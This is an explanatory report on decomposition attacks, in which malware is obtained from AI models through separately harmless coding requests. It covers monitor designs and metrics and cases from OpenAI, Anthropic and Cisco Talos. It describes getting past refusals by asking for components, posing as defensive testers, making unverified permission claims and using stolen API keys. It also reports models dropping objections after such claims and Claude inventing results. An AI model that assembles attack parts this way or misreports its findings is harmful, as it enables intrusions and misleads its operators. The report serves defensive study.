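# Malware assembled from individually harmless coding requests, and how AI services can detect it

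## How ordinary coding requests can add up to malware

A decomposition attack gets a harmful result, such as malware, from an AI model by splitting the work into requests that each look acceptable and combining the answers. Companies that offer AI models as a service train them to refuse requests for malware, but a person who is refused can ask for the program's parts one at a time, each worded as routine coding, and join them elsewhere. This is hard for the service to detect because the evidence is spread across a set of requests, and most safeguards examine only one request or one conversation at a time.

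### What malware does, and which other programs do the same

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions of malware from US government publications. The most common one covers software intended to perform "an unauthorized process" that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. This definition depends on circumstances outside the code, namely whether the machine's owner agreed to the process and what the author meant it to do. In *What is Malware?*, the malware analyst Zeltser likewise says that a program counts as malware less because of its capabilities than because of how an attacker uses it.

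A keylogger, as NIST's *key logger* defines it, records which keys someone presses in order to obtain passwords or encryption keys. Ransomware encrypts the files on a device, making them and the systems that rely on them unusable, and its operators demand money for decryption. They often also threaten to sell or leak stolen data, according to *Ransomware FAQs*, a public guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Command and control is the channel through which an attacker sends instructions to infected machines and receives data from them. MITRE's *Command And Control*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, adds that attackers commonly try to make this traffic resemble normal network traffic.

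All of these programs are built from components, each of which performs one function, such as file encryption or network communication. Legitimate programs need the same components. Espanso, for example, is a text expander, a tool that replaces a typed abbreviation with longer text, and it has to intercept every key press to notice the abbreviation. Its developer acknowledges in the documentation that it detects key presses as a keylogger would, but says that it logs nothing. TextExpander, a similar product, does store keystrokes. It holds up to 30 recent ones in memory, or up to 300 with one optional feature, and clears them when the user switches applications. So even storing keystrokes does not distinguish a harmful program from a legitimate one.

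Remote administration shows the same overlap, but here attackers take over the legitimate product itself. CISA (2023) announced joint guidance with the FBI, the National Security Agency and two other bodies on the legitimate uses and abuse of remote access software. CISA's *Guide to Securing Remote Access Software* calls this software a flexible way for organisations to oversee their computers, and warns that attackers increasingly co-opt it.

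| Function | What it does in malware | Legitimate software that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads keystrokes | Captures passwords (keylogger) | Text expanders, keyboard-shortcut tools |
| Encrypts files | Locks a victim's data (ransomware) | Backup programs, disk encryption |
| Starts with the computer | Keeps the harmful program running after a restart | Backup schedulers, chat programs, security software |
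| Contacts a server | Carries command and control, or stolen data | Remote administration, software updaters |

A request for any one of these functions is dual-use, meaning that the function has both legitimate and harmful uses and the text of the request doesn't show which is intended. Legitimate users ask for the same functions as attackers, in what are called matched benign requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 91 tasks that models refuse, the 365 distinct pieces of functionality those tasks require, and 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces. The paper concludes that better classification of a single request's text cannot resolve the ambiguity, because blocking the request may harm an honest user and allowing it may give an attacker a necessary part.

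### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build refusal into a service in two places, starting with the model itself, which they train to decline harmful requests. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the most capable models receive this training. Less capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, often have a weaker version that a user can remove with further training.

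The other safeguard is a separate classifier, usually called a monitor, that reads the model's traffic and can block it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes any monitor by three design choices: which part of the exchange it receives, at which points it judges the exchange, and how it turns that input into a suspicion score. When the score reaches a threshold, the service blocks the exchange or passes it to a human reviewer.

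Which part of the exchange the monitor receives matters most for decomposition attacks, and descriptions of current practice differ a little. Sun and colleagues assume that most services judge only the current request. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, assume that the standard monitor also sees the conversation leading up to it. Under either description, the monitor does not use evidence from a user's other conversations.

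Per-request refusal is a safeguard that decides whether to answer by looking only at the current request. It is popular partly because it is fast. Sun and colleagues point out that a guard that reads only the request can finish while the model is still processing the prompt, so the user notices no delay. A guard that waits for the model's answer must either hold the text back or release the beginning, which can't be taken back if the guard later blocks the answer.

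### What exactly counts as a decomposition attack

The definition in Sun and colleagues is the most exact one available, and it works by counting functions. A harmful task *h* needs a set of functions, *I(h)*. The answer to a request *q* supplies some set of functions, *Cap(q)*, which may be empty. The attacker keeps everything that the answers have supplied so far. A series of requests *q₁ … qₙ* is then a decomposition attack on *h* under these conditions:

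- the service would refuse a direct request for *h*;
- it would allow each *qᵢ* if it judged that request alone;
- no single answer is enough, so *I(h)* is not contained in any one *Cap(qᵢ)*;
- the answers together are enough, so *I(h)* ⊆ *Cap(q₁)* ∪ … ∪ *Cap(qₙ)*.

Suppose a task needs functions A, B and C. The service answers a separate request for each, so the attacker gets all three. Blocking any one request would have stopped the task, provided the attacker could not ask again or find that function elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also exclude tasks that the attacker's own model could complete unaided, since no safeguard on the service would prevent those.

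Pramod and colleagues use a looser formal condition, which requires only that the requests achieve the harmful goal together and that none achieves it alone. A series could meet this condition and still contain a step that any filter would refuse. Per-request refusal can't stop the attack when it meets the stricter requirement that every request be acceptable in isolation.

An attacker who has all the functions must still integrate them, which means joining them into a program that runs reliably and debugging it. Sun and colleagues therefore count success in two ways. In the abstract count, the attacker succeeds on receiving every required function. In the realised count, each answer must also pass its own tests, and the assembled output must pass a test of the whole task. A defender reading attack success rates needs to know which count was used, because the abstract count leaves out the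 work of integration.

An attack's success alone does not show how much the model contributed. That contribution is called uplift, which is what a person achieves with a given model beyond what they could achieve without it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) calculates uplift by taking the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model and subtracting the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the attack succeeds on 45% of tasks and the weak model on 5%, the uplift is 40 percentage points. This figure may overstate what the strong model adds for a skilled programmer, who can do much that a weak model cannot.

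Decomposition is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak gets a model to produce an answer that its developer meant it to withhold, so a reviewer can find the forbidden material in that answer. In a decomposition attack, each answer can be permissible on its own. Jones and colleagues argued in 2024 that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without ever producing a malicious output. A developer could therefore block every known jailbreak and still not prevent decomposition attacks.

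Gradual escalation within one chat is a different method, in which the user begins with harmless questions and moves step by step towards an objectionable one. A later message then reveals the purpose to a monitor that reads it in context. The literature does not consistently distinguish escalation from decomposition. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of malicious coding conversations, uses the name "code decomposition attack" for sequences of up to five subtasks in a single conversation, but it also adds jailbreak techniques to the subtasks and labels the turns on a scale from benign to explicitly malicious. A model that refuses many of these conversations may be reacting to the escalation or to the jailbreak wording, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of how it would respond to an attacker whose every request stays ordinary.

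### The four spans a defender can observe

If no single request gives the attack away, the defender has to look at more than one. There are four spans to choose from.

- **Request.** Per-request refusal uses this and nothing else.
- **Conversation.** Conversation-level monitoring judges a whole chat or agent session (a run in which the model carries out a series of steps with tools) instead of its latest message.
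- **Account.** Account-level monitoring judges all the activity of one account across its sessions.
- **Several accounts.** Cross-account linking groups activity from different accounts that may serve one purpose.

A service may miss the harm if it monitors too little of a user's activity at once. In the earlier example of a task that needs A, B and C, a user might ask about A and B in one conversation and C in another a week later. Checked one at a time, the requests are three ordinary questions. Checked by conversation, they are an incomplete pair and an unrelated item. The full set appears only when all of the account's conversations are checked together, and even that would fail if the second conversation took place under another account. Brown and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, identified one real operation by piecing together evidence from separate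 agent sessions.

Observing requests over time requires memory, so a stateful monitor judges each request together with stored evidence from earlier ones. In the account-level design by Brown and colleagues (2025), the service keeps a buffer of each user's past queries and responses under a stable identifier and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse. The system by Brown and colleagues (2026) compares each new request with related ones from other accounts. A longer transcript may be a poor substitute for stored evidence. Hills and colleagues (2026), cited by Pramod and colleagues, had an AI agent spread a covert side task over several code submissions. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, but a stateful monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

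Widening the span introduces other errors, because an account can contain several people's activity or only part of one person's. A software company whose developers share an account may well request every function in the table above within a month, for unrelated products. Sun and colleagues describe how a monitor can miss an attack if it splits one attacker's requests among separate histories, and how it can make innocent work look like an attack if it merges the requests of unrelated users.

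### How to score a monitor

Four measures recur in the evidence on monitoring. Suppose a monitor gives each of ten sessions a suspicion score. The two attacks score 9 and 5, and the eight legitimate sessions score 7, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The service flags every session that scores 6 or more, so it flags one attack and one legitimate session.

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the monitor catches. Here it is 1 of 2, or 50%.
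- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the monitor flags. Here it is 1 of 8 legitimate sessions, or 12.5%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 1 of 2, or 50%.
- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 equal to chance. The two attacks and eight legitimate sessions form 16 pairs, and the attack has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUC is about 0.94.

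Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch both attacks without adding false positives. The AUC would stay at 0.94 because it measures how the detector ranks cases, regardless of the threshold. It is therefore useful for comparing detectors but not very informative about what a service will experience on a given day.

Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If the threshold is back at 6 and there are 8,000 legitimate sessions instead of eight, with the same spread of scores, the monitor raises 1,000 false flags for its one correct flag, and precision drops to about 0.1%. Recall, the session-level false-positive rate and AUC stay the same. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid measures that change with the share of attacks, and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10% of benign sessions.

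The unit behind each percentage also needs checking. In the 2026 study, Brown and colleagues count an attack campaign as caught if the monitor denies any of its harmful requests, and they compute false positives per benign conversation. Recall is therefore the same whether the monitor blocks the first harmful step or only the last, so they report the time to detection separately.

A low overall false-positive rate can hide a high one among the people whose work most resembles an attack. Sun and colleagues write the overall rate for legitimate requests as an average of the block rates on matched benign requests and on all other legitimate requests, weighted by each group's share. Suppose 2% of legitimate requests are matched, and the monitor blocks half of them along with 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. That looks tolerable, but the monitor is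 blocking half the requests from people writing backup programs or text expanders. Sun and colleagues therefore set separate limits in their experiments, 1% for matched benign requests and 0.5% for unrelated traffic.

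## What the documented cases show

OpenAI, Anthropic and the security research group Cisco Talos have published accounts of people using commercial AI models for parts of harmful work. OpenAI and Anthropic examined activity on their own services, so they could see what users requested but rarely learned what users did with the answers. Talos examined records that attackers had left on their own computers, and these often included the finished tools.

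### Component code after a refusal

OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes the case closest to the definition of a decomposition attack. A Russian-speaking operator wanted a program for controlling other people's computers, tools for stealing passwords, and features to hide them from security software. ChatGPT refused the direct requests, including those for a keylogger and for exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The operator then asked for components instead, and the model supplied code that reads passwords saved in a browser, watches the clipboard or sends files elsewhere. It also helped debug the operator's code.

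OpenAI argues that such outputs are not inherently malicious unless someone uses them maliciously elsewhere. That is plausible for code that monitors the clipboard, which clipboard-history tools also do. It is less convincing for code that disguises a program from security software, which OpenAI itself classifies as help with evading detection. A stricter per-request filter might have blocked some of those requests without any other information about the user.

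The operator used a small number of accounts and returned to the same code across several conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. OpenAI does not explain what first alerted it. It linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. It then disabled the accounts and gave industry partners technical details that help them recognise the same operator.

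OpenAI thought the operator had probably assembled the parts outside ChatGPT but could not confirm it. The case is known to meet only part of the definition by Sun and colleagues. The service refused the direct request and allowed the parts, but nobody has established that the answers together were enough to build the malware. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model gave the operator capabilities unavailable from public sources. This finding does not measure uplift, because a model can save a programmer a great deal of time on a program that public sources already explain how to write.

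Korean-language operators in the same report used a cluster of accounts, each of which seems to have kept to one narrow job, such as setting up a server or converting a browser extension. Together, the accounts' requests covered malware, command and control, password theft and phishing emails. An account that only configures a server gives a reviewer little evidence of abuse, so detecting the pattern depended on linking the accounts. OpenAI noticed overlaps with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described, but found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign.

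A group working in Chinese asked for phishing emails and help with its tools, and over several sessions it moved towards a basic command-and-control program. OpenAI matched details of the code to malware that the security companies Volexity and Proofpoint were tracking. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI disabled both groups' accounts and shared indicators. It reports that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, but does not list specific refusals for either group.

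In all three cases, OpenAI used evidence from outside its service to identify the users. A provider with only its own logs would have had a harder time telling them from ordinary programmers.

In an earlier, more scattered case, a Russian-speaking actor developed Windows malware through a cluster of accounts, according to OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025). Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* adds that the actor worked in one-off sessions under temporary accounts, making small improvements each time. The full history of any one account would therefore contain very little of the project.

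OpenAI concludes that dual-use requests, which it calls a grey zone, make up a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees. It therefore focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

### An espionage campaign divided among AI agents

The users in OpenAI's cases ran the code themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents a campaign in which the model itself carried out most of the attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The operators tried to access roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

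The operators built their own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After a person chose a target, the software divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents did not receive the wider plan. The software also tracked progress and combined results from many sessions. People approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in or choosing which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

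Most of the hacking tools were existing open-source products, and the operators mainly developed ways to connect them. Claude overstated findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The operators gained Claude's cooperation partly by splitting up the work and partly by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and telling Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting the attack started. Anthropic does not list any requests that Claude refused, so readers cannot tell how far the splitting would have worked without the false story. This makes the campaign weaker evidence about decomposition than OpenAI's Russian-speaking case.

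Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than a person could type. That rate can reveal automated operations, but not a person asking for components by hand, as in OpenAI's cases. Anthropic detected the campaign after it was under way and does not say how long it had been running.

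Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the behaviour of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and scored each actor's risk from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 but used only 30 kinds of attack technique, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. A monitor that counted the different suspicious functions an account had requested would therefore not have singled out this group. The group differed in how its operators chained the techniques together and let the model act on the results.

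Anthropic has since found other attackers using the same arrangement. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. In one operation, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had a lead agent divide work among many other agents running in parallel. Stored records let each session continue where an earlier one had stopped. The operators targeted roughly fifty organisations, and Anthropic banned the associated accounts.

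In another operation, a French-speaking activist targeted political parties, media and think tanks in Europe and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the credentials that a customer's software uses to call an AI model, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. A service that monitors accounts can therefore find an attack that the account's owner knows nothing about.

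### Logs from attackers' own machines

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save a history of prompts on the user's computer. For its study *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco Talos collected such histories from people engaged in attacks, fraud and security research. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Where the conversations survived, Talos could follow a project from request to request and see what the model had refused.

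Talos concluded that the models' safeguards "did not provide much protection" and encountered no sophisticated technique for deceiving them. Operators commonly claimed to own a system or to have permission to test it, and the model often accepted the claim without checking it. Splitting risky work across sessions and files was also effective.

The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit for running intrusions without human involvement. Its makers divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found evidence of successful intrusions, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that a model had refused. As in the Anthropic campaign, the purpose was visible only in the agents' combined work.

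Another case poses a different problem for a monitor because the conversation exposed the operator's purpose too late. The operator asked for a tool to flood targets with traffic, claiming to be testing the protection on a home network, and the model built it after some questions about the target. Later messages suggested that the operator controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but the operator already had the basic functions. Under the scoring rule in the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues, a denial this late could still count as catching the attack.

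The claims of permission were harder to judge, because some were probably true. One user in the logs appeared to be a legitimate researcher working under a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The researcher's instruction file listed which systems were in scope and which were off limits. The model cooperated readily, and the work produced more than 40 catalogued findings. A service that refused everyone claiming permission would also have blocked this researcher.

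Models also treated similar claims differently. One Portuguese-speaking operator ran 64 recorded sessions of security testing, some of which may have been legitimate consultancy. In one conversation, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In others, it went on to password attacks after only a brief claim of ownership. The operator acknowledged that one server did not belong to the intended target, but later tested passwords against it.

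Another operator was building a system to send email to millions of old addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up, then reversed its position when the operator said they were former users of the same site. Elsewhere in the records, the operator had described the lists as other companies' audiences. In both cases the user's statements undercut the claim of permission, so a stateful monitor that retained those statements could have checked the claim against them.

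Provider records can contain the same kind of false claim. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes how the security firm OpenAnalysis studied more than 1,000 agent sessions recovered from a compromised server. The tasks looked like authorised testing but were part of real breaches. Anthropic now asks for evidence from outside the conversation in some cases. Guru and colleagues report that the company routes higher-risk dual-use work on its most capable models through a verification programme for defenders.

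Talos's verdict on safeguards is compatible with OpenAI's statement that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, although the two seem to conflict. OpenAI counts a refusal of an overt request as the safeguard working, while Talos looked at whether the operator eventually got the work done. Both findings are consistent with a case in which an operator is refused a keylogger and then obtains its parts. Talos does not report what providers did about the users in its logs, so some of them may already have lost their accounts.

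### How much the operator's skill mattered

Cisco Talos found that what operators achieved with AI depended largely on their existing skill. Unskilled users could build malicious projects that technically worked but had trouble improving or repairing them, while skilled users built far more effective systems. The cases below are some of those in which Talos comments on the operator's ability.

| What the operator wanted | Skill, as Talos assessed it | Result | Refusals |
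|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for flooding targets with traffic | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool, with constant effort to extend it | Repeated, after the basic tool existed |
| A bulk email system | Intermediate to advanced with email; novice to intermediate as a developer | A large platform with persistent faults | Objections, which the model dropped after an unverified claim |
| Passwords and access keys from vulnerable servers | Intermediate at running intrusions; novice to intermediate as a developer | Data from 54 apparent targets | Unknown, as Talos recovered no conversations |
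| Security testing of Brazilian websites, partly without clear permission | Junior to intermediate tester; less experienced as a developer | Some working test tools; about 1.9 million password guesses without a login | Inconsistent between conversations |

In several of these cases, the operator's skill in the trade did not match their skill in programming. The email operator understood how mail providers limit and judge bulk senders, but left the programming to the model. Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded what this person could do in practice. But the model spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems that its earlier changes had caused.

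Talos's finding has uneven support. All four operators in the table rank as intermediate or below in programming, so their cases provide little evidence about experts. Talos describes Hephaestus as an impressive product but does not rate its makers' skill separately. Inferring their skill from the product's quality would make the finding partly circular, since that quality may have come from a capable model. In September 2026, Anthropic warned investigators that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

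Guru and colleagues found only a weak relationship between technical skill and risk. Claude graded each actor's skill from their prompts and use of tools. After removing skill from their risk score, the researchers were left with a score that combines the actor's intent, the model's capacity to help and the actual or potential harm. Its correlation with skill was 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation. Talos instead judged how well the operator's projects worked, so a clumsy operator with access to a victim's network could do badly on Talos's measure and still receive a high risk score. A provider therefore has little reason to disregard accounts whose users seem inexperienced.

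Neither study compares what the operators did with what they could have done without AI, so neither measures uplift. Skilled users may have achieved the most overall, while less skilled users gained more relative to their starting point. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions, for example, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. An investigator quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that AI had made one group 30 to 50% faster.

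### Why the cases do not give a rate

The largest count comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had already banned and that had enough detail to classify. Of these, 560 (67%) used AI to develop malware. Because the accounts were selected this way, the percentage cannot be used to estimate how common this is among all users or all attackers. The researchers also do not separate people who asked for components from people who asked for malware outright.

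Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of actors as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study year and 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

The other sources give even less basis for a rate. OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that total includes scams and influence operations. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are not typical misuse and that it chose them because they were notable or new. Talos says most of the operators it studied persuaded a model to comply, but doesn't say how many it studied. Its logs also come only from people who used tools that save a history and left that history unprotected.

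The providers' reports omit people whose requests looked ordinary enough to escape notice, which makes decomposition attacks appear rarer than they are. Publishing the most striking cases also makes successful misuse appear more typical than it is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so each provider may have records of only part of an operation. To estimate how common decomposition attacks are even on its own service, a provider would need to investigate a random sample of accounts, including accounts that no monitor had flagged. None of these publications reports such an investigation.

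## Whether AI help lies in the components or in putting them together

The Russian-speaking operator OpenAI described used ChatGPT to write individual functions and to debug code the operator already had. OpenAI did not say which kind of help mattered more, but the difference affects what a monitor should look for. The evidence is scattered ordinary requests if AI mainly helps people write components, but it may be a half-finished program that a user brings back for repair if AI mainly helps with integration. The help that matters could also come later, when an attacker runs the malware and tries to keep security software from stopping it.

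### Three views of where the difficulty lies

The argument that AI's help lies in the components starts with the time it takes to write code, which limits how much a small group can produce. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reports that AI coding has sped up attackers' development of malware and the infrastructure behind it. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had already described productivity gains in malware development during the last quarter of 2025. Faster coding helps experts as well as beginners, because writing every part by hand takes time even for someone who knows how.

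The argument that AI's help lies in putting the code together is that attackers could get most of this code anyway. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied early use of generative AI among cybercriminals, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They found that coding specific to cybercrime already relied heavily on old, ready-made scripts, and that people with little skill got little from AI coding tools by comparison. Making borrowed or generated code work is a separate problem, and they note that people who program mainly by prompting get something running quickly but may then lose the time they saved to increasingly obscure bugs. Cisco Talos saw unskilled operators get stuck in the same way. In Google's data, attackers, like other users, mostly ask AI models for research and troubleshooting help.

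But the forum study also weakens the case for integration, because criminals can buy access to a finished tool as a service and have nothing to integrate. Hughes and colleagues trace this market to tools that were hard to use. Customers paid for help configuring and running them, and sellers later packaged the tool and the help together. Many people therefore found malware hard to operate even when someone else had written and assembled it.

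This history supports the third view, that the important help lies in operation and in avoiding detection. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues classified, 84% had used AI for what MITRE's catalogue calls defence evasion, compared with 67% for malware development. This shows that people sought help with evasion, but not that the help worked. Selection may also inflate the 84%, because a provider is more likely to notice and ban someone who asks how to get past security software than someone who asks how to encrypt files. The highest-risk and lowest-risk actors sought help with evasion at about the same rate. Work inside a victim's network distinguished the dangerous accounts. Only 54 accounts used AI to move between machines there, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

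Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that a Russian-speaking espionage group had used AI agents at this stage to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it if they did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, and its operators stepped in mainly to adjust the workflow. Defenders usually slow such a group by issuing new detections, which force it to rework its malware. Anthropic argues that automation could shift this burden back to defenders, "at least in theory", but does not report how long a rebuild took with or without AI. Spies built and replaced custom malware long before AI models existed, so this group probably gained speed rather than a new ability.

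The three views conflict less once we allow for differences in what people can do alone. Suppose an expert needs 20 days to write a program's components, 8 to integrate them and 4 to prepare the result for use. A model that cuts the writing time by 90% saves the expert 18 of the 32 days. A novice who can't debug would still have no working program unless the model also helped with debugging. An investigator therefore has to know what a person could have done without AI to say where the uplift lay in a real case.

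### A ransomware seller who seemed to depend on Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of an apparent novice, a UK-based ransomware seller whom Anthropic labelled GTG-5004. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware encrypted files on a victim's computer and on shared network drives, and made recovery harder. Anthropic analysed it and judged it capable.

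The seller seemed to need Claude to write the encryption and other complex components, and to fix problems. If so, Claude helped both to write the components and to put them together. Early versions of the product had basic encryption and concealment, later ones also hindered recovery, and the latest added command and control. Since each stage extended an existing program, Claude presumably helped fit the new functions into the old code as well as write them.

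The price list somewhat supports the third view. The seller asked $400 for the ransomware alone and $800 for a package with command and control. A separate tool for disguising programs from security software was listed at $1,200, three times as much as the ransomware. But these are asking prices, and Anthropic does not report how many copies the seller sold or whether any buyer infected anyone.

Anthropic inferred that the seller depended on Claude from how the seller used it, and nobody observed the seller working without it. A person who asks a model for everything may be unable to do the work or may just be saving effort. The seller could evidently package and advertise a product, and might have resold someone else's ransomware if Claude had not been available. Anthropic does not describe how the seller worded the requests or whether Claude refused any of them. The case is therefore evidence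 about whether Claude's help lay in the components or in putting them together, but not about whether splitting up the work got past a refusal.

In the same publication, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the malware. This developer could probably have written it by hand more slowly, although Anthropic does not say so. The two people's requests might look similar to a monitor, even though Claude apparently gave the seller an ability they had lacked and mostly saved the developer time.

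### VoidLink and what its developer contributed

VoidLink is a Linux malware framework that at first looked like the work of a professional team. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that one person probably directed an AI assistant to write almost all of it. The developer had exposed the source code and planning documents by leaving a directory open on a server. Work seems to have begun in late November 2025. By 4 December, the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

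This case favours the components view, since the model did nearly all the coding. To check how the work was done, Check Point Research gave the recovered specifications to the same coding tool, and the model began to produce code that resembled the original. The researchers write that the developer is still responsible for testing, integration and refining the specifications in this workflow, but also that the model probably tested the malware end to end. They did not have the full conversation history, so it is uncertain who did the integration.

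The developer's own skill is also hard to establish. In its first analysis of VoidLink, Check Point Research said the makers were proficient in several programming languages and knew operating systems in depth. That judgement became much less well supported when the company learned that AI had written the code. A later Check Point Research digest still credits the developer with deep security knowledge and a disciplined way of working. The developer apparently gave the model a small existing codebase and a design for command and control, which is better evidence of skill.

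Nobody knows how long this person would have needed without AI. Comparing the one week spent on VoidLink with the 20 to 30 weeks its planning documents give for three teams may greatly overstate the gain, because an AI model wrote that plan and nobody has shown that a human team would have needed so long. The number of lines is also a poor measure, because models often write more code than a task requires.

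Check Point could not tell whether the developer began with planning to get past the model's safeguards or simply to work efficiently, so VoidLink is not a confirmed decomposition attack either. It does show a limit of the forum study. Check Point notes in the digest that capable developers leave far fewer traces in open forums, so Hughes and colleagues may be right about most forum users and still miss people like this one.

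### What official assessments measure

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assesses that attackers are almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation". It expects AI to increase the number and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods, not by creating new kinds of attack. This supports the idea that AI helps with writing malware, but the NCSC does not distinguish between help with writing components and help with combining them. It also expected that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Anthropic's 2026 cases cast doubt on that forecast, since they include lone individuals who ran largely automated campaigns.

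In an earlier assessment, the NCSC rated how much AI would help different kinds of attacker. For social engineering (tricking people into giving access), it expected the least skilled to gain most, but "from low base". Likewise, a novice who gains a lot from AI help with malware may still be less dangerous than an expert.

Google has stronger evidence that AI speeds up malware development than that it helps malware avoid detection. Google Threat Intelligence Group names several malware families whose makers used AI to help conceal them, but says these uses are often experimental.

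The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has mostly tested what models can do by themselves. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks where a full attack took 32 and 7 steps respectively. Performance rose as the models received more computing power for each attempt, with no sign of levelling off. These results measure how much of an attack an agent can run by linking steps, but not how much a model helps a person build malware.

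AISI also commissioned a trial in which 157 people of differing skill attempted a set of hacking exercises, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half the participants had access to AI models. On the easiest full exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

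Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder exercises with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but did not improve every later step equally. The trial concerned lower-skilled attackers, so it cannot show what an expert like VoidLink's developer would gain.

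The trial's results were also soon out of date, because the participants had used 2025 models as chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person stepped in mainly when a process hung. On tasks like these, a user may no longer have to combine the steps. But the target systems were passive, so the result is weak evidence of whether an attacker could avoid a defender who was looking for them.

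### What a controlled study of malware would need

No public trial appears to have compared people building malware with and without AI. The exercises in the AISI-commissioned trial covered networks, operating systems and software flaws, but none required participants to produce a finished malicious program. A trial of malware building would need participants of known skill, a fair comparison group, a test of the finished program and a safe place to work.

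Researchers would have to measure skill before the trial started, and measure programming separately from security. Talos's bulk-email operator, for example, knew that trade much better than programming. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) sorted 62 employees into experts and novices by asking about their experience. This approach is weaker because people often misjudge their own ability, and a few experts in the novice group could hide a real effect.

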